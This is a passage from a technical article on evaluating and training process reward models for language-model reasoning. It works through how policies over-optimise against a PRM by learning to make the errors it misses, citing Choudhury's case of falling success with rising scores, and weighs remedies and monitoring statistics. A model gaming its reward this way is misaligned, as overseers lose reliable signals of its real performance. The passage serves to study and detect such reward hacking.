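where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential means that a small difference in score can have a large effect when β is small.

In an invented example, a policy's next step has a 70% chance of being correct, in which case the PRM scores it at 0.90. It has a 20% chance of being an error that the PRM scores low, at 0.10, and a 10% chance of being an error that the PRM wrongly scores high, at 0.95.

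| Penalty β | Correct steps | Errors the PRM approves | Errors the PRM rejects | Average score | Share of errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 13% | 5% | 0.87 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% | 0.91 | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 64% | under 0.1% | 0.93 | under 0.1% |

The PRM gives each kind of step the same score in every row. With a strong penalty, training improves the policy, but the PRM's error detection rate falls from 67% to 27% because the policy no longer makes most of the errors the PRM could detect. With a weak penalty, the policy learns to make the errors that the PRM doesn't detect. The average score rises in every row, even when most steps are wrong.

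Much of the loss in accuracy occurs because the PRM scores approved errors 0.05 higher than correct steps. If both scored 0.90, approved errors would never exceed 12.5% of all steps, however weak the penalty. Real training does not follow this calculation exactly, because the policy can learn only from the steps it samples.

To separate the two effects, a researcher could train one copy of a policy on final answers and another on the PRM's scores, then measure the PRM's accuracy on solutions from each. Suppose the PRM's error detection rate falls from 60% to 50% on the first copy's solutions and to 25% on the second's. If the two copies had improved by similar amounts, ordinary drift would account for about 10 points of the 35-point fall on the second copy, and selection pressure for about 25.

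### What a static score guarantees

Suppose an evaluator measures a PRM's accuracy on solutions by the starting policy π₀, and training then produces π₁. Let m(r) be 1 if the PRM judges solution r correctly and 0 otherwise. For a given problem,

change in accuracy = Σ [π₁(r) − π₀(r)] × m(r)

The total variation distance (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some solutions to others:

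TV = ½ Σ |π₁(r) − π₀(r)|

In the worst case, all of that probability moves from solutions the PRM judges correctly to solutions it judges wrongly, and accuracy falls by TV. A result called Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of drift that developers often estimate during training:

|change in accuracy| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL is the average of ln(π₁(r) / π₀(r)) over the new policy's solutions, measured in nats. The same limit holds for a set of problems if TV and KL are averaged over them.

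A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change. A sharper inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), lowers the limit at 2 nats only to 93 points.

These figures are for the divergence over a whole solution, which is the sum of the divergence at each token. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token solution has a divergence of 0.5 nats, which allows a change of up to 50 points, and a 2,000-token solution has a divergence of 2 nats. To keep the limit at 10 points for a 500-token solution, the average would have to stay below 0.00004 nats per token.

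The limit applies only if the evaluator tested the PRM on the starting policy's solutions. Other models wrote the solutions in benchmarks such as ProcessBench, and those solutions may already be too far from the policy's for any guarantee to hold, even before training starts.

The labelling rule must also stay fixed. This assumption is reasonable for correctness labels but not for value labels, which change as training changes the policy, as Gao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026).

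The actual change is often much smaller than the limit, because KL also counts differences in wording that don't affect the PRM's verdicts. In the invented example with β = 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.10 nats, which allows a change of up to 22 points, but the PRM's plain accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%.

### Why the guarantee does not cover accuracy on errors

In the same example, the error detection rate falls by 40 points. The 22-point limit does not apply to this rate because the rate is an average over errors only, and training changes which errors remain. If errors are rare, a small shift in the policy's probabilities can replace nearly all of them.

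Suppose a policy is correct 95% of the time. Out of every 100 solutions, the PRM accepts all 95 correct ones and 1 of the 5 flawed ones. Training then fixes the 4 errors that the PRM rejected but not the one it accepted, which raises the policy's accuracy to 99%. The PRM judges 99 of every 100 solutions correctly both before and after training, but the share of errors it detects falls from 80% to zero.

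A guarantee for the error detection rate also has to include how often the policy is wrong:

|change in error detection rate| ≤ TV / (the larger of the error rates before and after training)

With an error rate of 5%, a TV of 5 points allows any change in the error detection rate, and a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats permits that TV. Therefore, no limit on KL alone can keep the error detection rate stable. The same applies to ProcessBench F1, because one of its two components is the accuracy on flawed solutions.

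### Falling success and rising scores

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* reports a case that resembles the last rows of the invented example. Its author, Sanjiban Choudhury, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM started from the same model and was trained on 10,000 of the policy's attempts. Each action's training label was the average discounted reward of the attempts in which the policy took that action in the same situation.

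Choudhury then trained the policy to choose actions that the PRM scored highly. After step 400, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's average score on validation tasks kept rising. A PRM that still predicted success accurately would have given lower scores as the policy got worse.

The size of the fall in success rate is uncertain. ALFWorld's two evaluation sets have fewer than 140 games each, so a difference between two success rates on either set has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Over-optimisation is still a likely explanation for the fall, because the PRM's score rose at the same time.

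Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. Their scores all rose together, perhaps because PRMs trained on one policy's attempts make the same mistakes.

However, a PRM can remain useful through a moderate amount of training. The first PRM learned only from the starting policy's attempts. When it chose among 16 possible actions at each turn, it raised that policy's success rate from 64.9% to 67.9%. It also raised the success rate of the next policy, which had been trained on the PRM's scores, from 73.9% to 84.3%. The gains were about 4 and 14 games out of 134, so the PRM may not have become better at choosing actions, but it was clearly still useful.

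### Retraining and updating the PRM

One remedy is to retrain the PRM on the new policy's attempts. Choudhury did this between rounds, and the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds of policy training. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the current PRM. He also penalised each new policy for diverging from the previous policy rather than from the original, because he had trained the current PRM on the previous policy's attempts.

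Retraining requires expensive new step labels. Implicit PRMs avoid this cost by learning from final answers alone. An implicit PRM is a language model φ whose score for a solution is

score = β × Σ log [probability of each token under φ / its probability under a reference model]

Here β only sets the scale of the score. Training raises a solution's total score if its answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong, and each token's reward is its contribution to that total. Every solution the policy writes can then supply new training data, as long as a program can check the answer.

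PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses this approach to update the PRM throughout training. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps only problems for which the policy's attempts include both right and wrong answers. The PRM then learns from the same attempts used to train the policy.

Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Their GRPO runs based the reward only on final answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.7 and 0.9 points higher with PRIME for two Qwen3 policies, but 0.3 and 0.6 points lower for two Llama policies. The comparison did not include PRIME with a frozen PRM, so it does not show how much updating the PRM helped.

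Gao and colleagues argue that implicit PRMs also have a basic weakness, which is that training constrains only a solution's total score. Many ways of dividing that score among tokens therefore fit the data equally well, including some that reward formatting. Their model, IPVRM, learns a score for every partial solution. If an attempt ends in the right answer, training raises the score at every point along it. In effect, each point gets a Monte Carlo label based on a single completion.

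Updating a PRM while the policy trains can be worse than leaving it frozen. In a test of IPVRM with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, simple updating made the reward model's accuracy fall quickly towards chance, and the policy learned less than one trained with a frozen reward model.

They blame an imbalance between right and wrong answers. In their training runs, only about 8% of the Llama policy's attempts succeeded, so a reward model could fit most labels by predicting failure every time. They tried two corrections. One gives more weight to the rarer outcome. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.9 and each wrong attempt 0.1. Both groups then have the same total weight:

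0.10 × 0.9 = 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09

The other correction adds the log-odds of the policy's success rate on the problem to the reward model's score during training. This term already accounts for the problem's difficulty, so the reward model has to learn which attempts succeed. Each correction stabilised training, and using both worked best.

Simple updating was less harmful when the policy was Qwen3-0.6B, which succeeded in about 23% of training attempts. After training with IPVRM, its average accuracy was 15.4% with simple updating and 16.7% with both corrections. GRPO with final answers only gave 14.5%. The milder imbalance between successful and failed attempts may explain why simple updating did less harm, but Gao and colleagues did not report a frozen version for this policy.

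The reference model in the formula can become outdated too. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the ratio of their probabilities varies more, which makes updates less stable. Using the policy that wrote the current batch as the reference, instead of the original model, raised average accuracy from 15.2% to 16.7% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% for Llama-3.2-1B.

### Joint training in RLAnything

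Wang and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model together without human step labels. Their reward model starts as a prompted language model that reasons about each step and then votes 1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. Each step gets three votes. Let O be 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails. The reward for the policy's step is

R = O + average of the votes

and the reward for each vote is R × the vote. If two of the three votes are positive, their average is 1/3. In a successful attempt, R is 1.33, so a positive vote earns 1.33 and a negative one −1.33. In a failed attempt, R is −0.67, so a positive vote earns −0.67 and a negative one 0.67.

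With these settings, the outcome always determines which vote earns more. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards rejecting sound steps in failed attempts, as in IPVRM. Quadrupling the votes' weight in the reward model's training raised its step accuracy in the text game from 55.5% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%.

The table compares a fixed reward model with joint training. In the third version, another language model also rewrote tasks that the policy solved more than 80% or less than 20% of the time.

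| Setting | Training method | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks | Reward model's step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Fixed reward model | 48.3% | 19.8% | 86.0% |
| Computer use | Joint training | 49.6% | 20.0% | 88.7% |
| Computer use | Joint training, adapted tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 91.3% |
| Text game | Fixed reward model | 51.1% | 59.3% | 47.0% |
| Text game | Joint training | 55.6% | 61.8% | 52.4% |
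| Text game | Joint training, adapted tasks | 60.2% | 63.6% | 56.4% |

Joint training alone helped the text-game policy more than the computer-use policy, whose gains were so small that they could be noise. Adapting the tasks improved both policies further. Wang and colleagues argue that tasks with both successes and failures give the reward model more balanced training data. This is consistent with the problem Gao and colleagues found with simple updating.

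Step accuracy was measured on attempts by the original policies, using the majority of eight verdicts by a stronger model as the label. Joint training raised step accuracy from 56.5% to 67.1% on text-game attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, which was not the policy being trained, so the reward model's improvement was not limited to the policy it trained with. But attempts by later versions of the policy were not labeled, so we cannot tell whether the fixed reward model became less accurate on them or whether joint training would have prevented that.

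### Training PRMs on harder errors

A developer can also try to remove a PRM's weaknesses before the policy learns to exploit them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a PRM against a second model, which was trained to insert errors into correct steps from the MATH dataset. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B. The second model receives a reward of 1 for an error that the PRM labels as correct, 0 for an error that the PRM labels as incorrect, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

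The PRM and its opponent take turns learning, and half of the PRM's examples are errors by current and earlier versions of the opponent. The earlier errors are included to keep the PRM from forgetting them. Juneja and colleagues observed that the opponent's errors became more subtle. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of probabilities where a weighted average was needed.

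The resulting PRM, APRM, guided four policies on five mathematics benchmarks. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing PRM, ReST-MCTS. Averaging the benchmark scores in their results gives smaller gains, between 1.8 and 2.9 points for each policy. They also claim that PRMs trained on fixed data can become harmful as policies get stronger, citing a 7.6-point loss for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B. That claim depends on a reported average of 72.6, but the five scores average 79.9, which is less than a point below the best prompting method.

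Their reinforcement learning test is more relevant to policy drift. They trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with three different rewards.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

APRM gave the best results on all three benchmarks. Adversarial training may have made APRM harder to exploit, or it may have been a better PRM from the start. Measuring both PRMs' accuracy on the policy's solutions during training would help distinguish these explanations.

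The opponent also differs from the policy because it edits correct solutions, so it may never produce some of the errors that a policy would learn to make. Juneja and colleagues found that APRM often missed cases where a solution used a theorem without checking its conditions, perhaps because the opponent rarely produced such errors. A policy could learn to make this mistake during training.

The opponent's rewards also depend on an automatic check, which compares an edited step with the reference using features such as shared numbers and the order of operations. If the check labeled a harmless rewording as an error, the PRM would learn to reject correct steps.

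Agrawal and colleagues address selection pressure more directly with PRISM, which trains PRMs to rank a correct next step above a wrong one. They call it "policy-aware" because they judge a PRM by what happens when it guides or trains a policy. PRISM does not use solutions from a policy's later checkpoints.

PRISM's training data consist of pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution. For each pair, the loss is

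−log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step)

where σ is the sigmoid function. This targets the small difference that caused so much damage in the invented example, where wrongly approved steps scored 0.05 more than correct ones. Human labels from PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong choice for an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. Such a step may be true but comes too early. A policy that validly skips steps might therefore get low scores from this PRM.

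PRISM, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, approved 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%. It also approved fewer correct steps, 87.3% instead of 95.4%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because wrong approvals can steer a policy towards bad reasoning, while wrong rejections mostly slow its search. That assumes the policy can find other acceptable steps. If a PRM consistently rejected a valid method, training could remove that method from the policy's solutions.

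Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy were trained with GRPO, one using the original PRM and the other using PRISM. The copy trained with PRISM scored much higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly higher on MATH500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Both copies scored zero on AIME. The GSM8K difference is too large to be sampling noise in the test questions, but it could vary between training runs. The results don't include the policy's accuracy before training, so they don't show whether either PRM improved it.

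*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes PURE, a simpler remedy that changes how the policy uses the scores. When the scores of future steps are added up, a policy can gain by writing more steps that the PRM overrates. PURE instead bases the reward on the lowest-scoring step, so extra high-scoring steps cannot make up for a low-scoring one. However, a wrong step that the PRM scores highly would still not be penalized.

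### Training a new policy with an old reward model

A reward model that works throughout one training run may still fail in another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this before PRMs became common, using small simulated environments and control tasks instead of language models. The researchers learned reward functions from preferences and then used them to train new policies from scratch. Some reward functions failed to train the new policies, and how badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

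One plausible reason is that a reward model updated alongside a policy mainly learns to correct that policy's mistakes. By the end of training, its recent training data may include few examples of the policy's early mistakes or of mistakes the policy never made. A new policy could make either kind of mistake and receive high rewards. Keeping earlier errors in the training data, as Juneja and colleagues did, addresses only the shortage of early mistakes.

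*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats this kind of test with reward functions corrected using feedback. New policies with different random starting points reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. So a reward function that works for a new policy can still fail under longer optimisation.

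The same test would be useful for PRIME, IPVRM and RLAnything, since their reward models change during training. Wang and colleagues came close to it when they trained a computer-use policy using only their optimised reward model's scores. This policy outperformed one trained on outcomes from human-written checking programs. The result is encouraging, but a full test would also compare several new policies and vary the length of training.

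### Static scores and later checkpoints

None of these experiments correlates PRMs' scores on a static test with their accuracy on later checkpoints of a policy. Gao and colleagues provide some related evidence. For each reward model, they report ProcessBench F1 and the accuracy that policies reached after GRPO training with it. DPO-RM in the table is an implicit reward model trained on pairs of better and worse solutions.

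| Policy | Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Policy accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | DPO-RM | 27.8 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | IPVRM | 39.1 | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO-RM | 27.5 | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Implicit PRM | 27.9 | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IPVRM | 34.0 | 4.7% |

For Qwen3-0.6B, reward models with higher static scores produced better policies. For Llama-3.2-1B, the differences after training are too small to show whether the same is true. The Qwen result suggests that a static score can help predict which reward model is worth using for training, although three reward models per policy is very little evidence. The result doesn't show that the better reward models stayed accurate, because the policy's final accuracy also depends on the answer checker, which supplied part of the reward. IPVRM also changed during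 training, so its F1 applies only to the version at the start.

In the same experiments, the reward model Q-RM scored 38.2 on ProcessBench with Qwen3-0.6B, almost as high as IPVRM. The policy trained with Q-RM reached 13.7% accuracy, below the 14.5% from training with final answers alone. Reward models with similar scores on a static benchmark therefore need not produce similarly accurate policies. However, Gao and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning method with Q-RM, which may explain the result.

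A direct study would train a policy with each of several PRMs and label solutions from each policy's checkpoints. It would need a fair number of PRMs, because with six, the correlation between static scores and later accuracy would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

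## Designing an evaluation for a particular policy

A developer who wants to know how well a PRM judges a particular policy's solutions has to label some of those solutions. Published scores can help narrow the choice of PRMs, but they measure performance on other models' solutions.

### Naming the policy and its use

Here, the policy is a specific checkpoint together with its prompt, sampling temperature, length limit and way of dividing solutions into steps. The PRM also has settings, such as its threshold and the rule for combining step scores. Liu and colleagues recommend recording all of these as part of the reward.

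They also advise testing a PRM in the way the developer will use it. For best-of-N selection, that means measuring accuracy at several values of N. For search, it means running the PRM inside the search algorithm. For training, it means doing a trial training run and testing the resulting policy independently.

In their experiment on MATH500, for example, they combined six PRMs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Mistral model trained for mathematics. The table shows three of the PRMs.

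| PRM | ProcessBench score, MATH | Mistral, best-of-8 | Mistral, beam search | Qwen, best-of-8 | Qwen, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.2 | 49.6% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 66.5 | 44.2% | 47.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.1 | 48.0% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Skywork-PRM-7B has the lowest ProcessBench score of the three but gave the best results with the Mistral policy. Many of the gaps could be noise, since there were only 500 problems, but Skywork's 5.4-point lead over the PRM800K model in best-of-8 is probably real. That lead disappears when Qwen is the policy. A developer who chose between Skywork and the PRM800K model by ProcessBench score would have picked the worse one for the Mistral policy.

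How the PRM will be used also determines which solutions to label. During search, a PRM mostly scores partial solutions whose earlier steps it has already approved. Solutions sampled without the PRM's guidance would contain too few of the errors it misses, so the developer should label partial solutions taken from real searches.

### Sampling and labelling the policy's solutions

The problems should resemble those the policy will be used on and be absent from the PRM's training data. A PRM trained on the same problems might identify a right answer without evaluating the reasoning. Pandit and colleagues reduced this risk by taking problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later.

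The policy should then solve the problems with its normal settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between problems. Awkward solutions should also stay in the sample. Pandit and colleagues removed solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps, but a developer whose policy writes that way needs to know how the PRM handles them.

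Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend training data that resemble the model's output in use, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. In an evaluation, these extra examples would make the PRM look worse than it is, so their results belong in a separate row.

An answer checker can cheaply find many flawed solutions, but it misses those that reach the right answer. Suppose 5% of a policy's solutions have a wrong answer, and 4% of the rest contain a faulty step. Then 43% of the flawed solutions have a right answer, and experts would have to read about 2,500 right-answer solutions to find 100 flawed ones. If that costs too much, the developer can measure error detection on wrong-answer solutions alone, as long as they disclose this restriction when reporting the results.

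Experts should mark the first error in each solution without seeing the PRM's scores, and the solutions they read should not be chosen using those scores. If experts read only the solutions that the PRM rejected, its error detection rate would be 100%. Solutions on which the experts disagree should be reported separately, because dropping them could remove the subtlest errors. The PRM's threshold should be set on a separate batch of the policy's solutions.

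### Results to report for each generator

The main results to report are the acceptance rate on correct solutions (TPR), the error detection rate (TNR), the share of first errors located and the calibration error. Each generator should have its own row, with the number of solutions behind each figure, because a pooled score such as ProcessBench's can be high even when the result on the policy's solutions is poor.

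TPR and TNR need separate columns because very different PRMs can have similar combined scores. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 on PRMBench and ThinkPRM-7B scored 64.3. But ThinkPRM-7B rejected 50.9% of wrong steps and accepted 83.3% of correct ones, while the Qwen model rejected 30.7% and accepted 95.4%.

The two kinds of mistake also affect best-of-N differently. Agrawal and colleagues consider a verifier that only accepts or rejects, with a very large number of solutions to choose from. If it sometimes accepts wrong solutions, accuracy levels off below 100%. If its only mistake is rejecting some correct solutions, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

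They prove this for each kind of mistake on its own. Real verifiers make both kinds, and the limit on final accuracy is then the verifier's precision. If the policy solves a problem half the time and TNR is 70%, the limit is 77% if TPR is 100% but only 63% if TPR is 50%. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions therefore also lowers the final accuracy, unless the verifier never accepts a wrong one.

The policy itself must finish the partial solutions used to measure calibration. Small samples exaggerate the expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated PRM spreads its scores evenly over ten bins and the policy finishes each partial solution once, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 partial solutions and 0.03 with 1,000. Each generator should therefore contribute the same number of partial solutions, so that their ECEs can be compared.

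### A grid of verifiers and generators

Testing several verifiers on several generators gives a grid with a detection rate in each cell. Besides the policy, useful generators are an earlier checkpoint, a weaker model from the same family, and a model of similar strength from another family. Comparing verifiers on one generator's solutions shows which verifier suits that generator, since all the verifiers are tested on the same solutions. Comparing generators under one verifier is harder because the generators fail on different problems.

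Suppose a PRM detects 80% of errors on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, regardless of which model made them. If easy problems account for 70% of a weak generator's flawed solutions but only 10% of the policy's, the PRM would detect 68% of the weak generator's errors and 44% of the policy's. This 24-point gap is due entirely to the different shares of easy and hard problems. It disappears if the developer uses only problems that both models got wrong and takes one flawed solution from each model per problem.

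Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to all 15 of their generators at once. A developer with one policy can keep more problems by applying it to the policy and one other generator at a time. Both methods keep only problems that the policy sometimes gets wrong, which may be much harder than the problems it usually gets. The developer can use these shared problems to compare generators and the full sample to predict how the PRM will perform in use.

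If too few problems overlap, the developer can match problems by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tested an estimate that needs no reference answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem K = 8 times and measured how much its answers varied:

difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K

where pⱼ is the share of attempts that gave answer j. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all differ. Their main findings about difficulty held up with this measure. However, a problem on which the small model always makes the same mistake would count as easy.

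The grid cannot show why a PRM does worse on one generator, because generators differ in strength, family and style at once. Having an editor rewrite the same solutions in another style would test the effect of style. Separating strength from family requires several generators of different strengths in each family.

### Leaving one generator out of the training data

A held-out-generator test measures how much worse a PRM performs on the policy's solutions when its training data contain none of them. As in the transfer experiment, the developer trains two PRMs that differ only in their training solutions. One training set includes solutions by the policy, and the other replaces them with more solutions by the remaining generators. Both PRMs then judge new solutions by the policy.

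Suppose the first PRM locates 58% of the policy's first errors and the second locates 49%. The second might be a worse PRM overall, so both should also judge solutions from a generator whose solutions appear in both training sets. If they locate 60% and 61% of that generator's first errors, the 9-point gap is specific to the policy.

The loss also depends on which generators remain in the training data. If they include a close relative of the policy, the loss could look small, so a stricter test leaves out the whole model family. For a policy still in training, the developer can train the PRM on solutions from early checkpoints and test it on solutions from later ones. The test measures how much it helps to include the policy's solutions, but not whether the PRM learned from their style, methods or errors.

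It also requires training new PRMs. With a finished PRM, a developer can only compare generators inside and outside its training data, and the outside generators may make errors that are harder to find.

### Reweighting an existing test set

If labels for the policy are scarce, the developer can reweight an existing test set to match the policy's errors. Let qₖ be the share of the policy's errors that are of type k, and Lₖ the share of such errors that the PRM locates in the test set. Then

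estimated L for the policy = Σ qₖ Lₖ

The figures in this example are invented.

| Error type | Share of test-set errors | Share of policy's errors | Located by the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| False premise | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Missing case | 5% | 30% | 20% |

The PRM locates 67% of first errors in the test set, but the estimate for the policy is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 42%. With 200 flawed solutions, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points for the test-set figure and about 10 points for the reweighted estimate, which is less precise because only ten missing cases carry 30% of the weight.

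If the set had no missing-case errors, reweighting could not make up for their absence. The other two types contribute 36 points, and the PRM might locate anywhere from none to all of the missing-case errors, so L could be anything from 36% to 66%. Ignoring missing-case errors and rescaling the other two types would give 51%, which estimates L for a policy that never misses a case.

Reweighting also assumes that errors of the same type are equally hard to find in both sets. A strong policy's false premises may be subtler than those in the test set, which would make the estimate too high.

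The developer still has to find out the policy's error mix. If experts label 100 flawed solutions to do this, their labels also estimate L directly, with a margin of about 10 points and without the extra assumption. Reweighting therefore saves work mainly when a model can sort the errors by type. Zhou and colleagues' three categories of surface error would not be enough for this because they do not separate a false premise from a missing case.

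### How many solutions to label

For a detection rate L measured on n independent flawed solutions,

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(L(1 − L) / n)

With L = 60% and n = 200, the margin is about 7 points. Comparing two checkpoints takes more solutions. To have an 80% chance of finding a real change from L₁ to L₂ at the 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [L₁(1 − L₁) + L₂(1 − L₂)] / (L₁ − L₂)²

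Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% requires 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385, flawed solutions from each checkpoint. The number of attempts needed to collect them depends on how often the policy is wrong.

| Share of solutions that are flawed | Attempts for 200 flawed solutions | Attempts for 385 flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | about 960 |
| 20% | 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 7,700 |
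| 1% | 20,000 | 38,500 |

These figures assume that every flawed solution is to a different problem. A policy that errs 5% of the time probably makes most of its errors on a few hard problems, and a PRM that misses an error once may miss it again in another attempt at the same problem. If each problem supplies m flawed solutions and the PRM's results on them have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many solutions. With ten flawed solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 385 solutions are equivalent to only about 104 independent ones. Adding new problems therefore helps much more than adding attempts at the old ones.

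Miller gives a general formula for this correction, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of 7 points should be 12 to 17 points.

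Pairing can reduce the number of labels needed. When two PRMs judge the same solutions, the developer should analyse the difference on each solution instead of comparing two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated samples, can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. To compare a PRM's results on two checkpoints of the policy, the developer can pair flawed solutions to the same problem, one from each checkpoint. If the PRM's results on the two have a correlation of 0.3, about 270 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point fall. But those pairs leave out every problem the later checkpoint has learned to solve.

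Detection may have fallen even if the evaluation finds no significant difference between checkpoints. With 200 flawed solutions per checkpoint, an observed fall of 3 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the real fall could be as large as 13 points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. If the true detection rate stays at 60%, about 300 flawed solutions per checkpoint give an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point fall with a one-sided 5% test.

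### Relabelling and monitoring during training

Liu and colleagues recommend labelling new solutions periodically as a policy changes but give no interval. It would be reasonable to label a batch from the starting policy, one from early in training and one from any checkpoint the developer intends to keep. A change to the PRM, the problems or the solution format should also prompt a new batch. These batches are needed even when the KL divergence is low, because the error detection rate can still change when errors are rare.

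Routine batches can be small, because about 95 flawed solutions per checkpoint are enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 40%. The developer can label more if the result looks suspicious. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, and twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one even if nothing has changed. Comparing two batches from the same checkpoint is a useful control, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses it. If the two detection rates differ by more than the margin of error, something is wrong with the sampling or the labels.

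Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring four things between batches: the distribution of scores, rejection rates, disagreement among verifiers, and high-scoring solutions with weak independent support. The last is the most direct signal when problems have known answers, because the developer can calculate, without new labels, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the PRM accepts. If each training step has 1,000 attempts and 20% are wrong, an acceptance rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for one step and 2 over ten steps. The margins are somewhat larger if the attempts repeat the same problems. This check misses faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer, and grading errors distort it more as the policy improves.

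A rising average score is harder to interpret, since it should rise if the policy is improving. It becomes a warning sign if it keeps rising while accuracy on an independent test stays flat or falls, as in Choudhury's experiment. The spread of scores also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and others that an accurate reward model may still train a policy poorly if it gives similar scores to all of the policy's outputs.

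Rejection rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a PRM has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 60%. If the policy's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the rejection rate should fall from 21.5% to 10.5%. A fall to 7.5% would suggest that TNR had dropped to 30%, assuming TPR had not changed.

Disagreement among verifiers can reveal a problem even without reference answers, but only if the verifiers make different mistakes, and Choudhury's PRMs apparently did not. A verifier with a different base model and label source would be a better check.

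### Human, model and formal labels

No source of labels is entirely independent of the generator.

| Label source | Main cost | Dependence on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Hours of skilled work | Persuasive or difficult solutions hide more errors |
| Strong model | Model calls, plus expert checks | Misses more errors by strong or related generators |
| Formal check | Writing the problem and solution in a formal language | Works only for generators that can write valid formal solutions |

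Hard2Verify took over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about 2.5 hours each. At that rate, labelling 385 flawed proofs would take about 960 hours per checkpoint, plus time for any flawless ones. Shorter solutions to easier problems would take far less time.

Expert labels can also be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and others in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also warn that models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong. Human labels may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, which would make a PRM's detection rate hard to compare between checkpoints.

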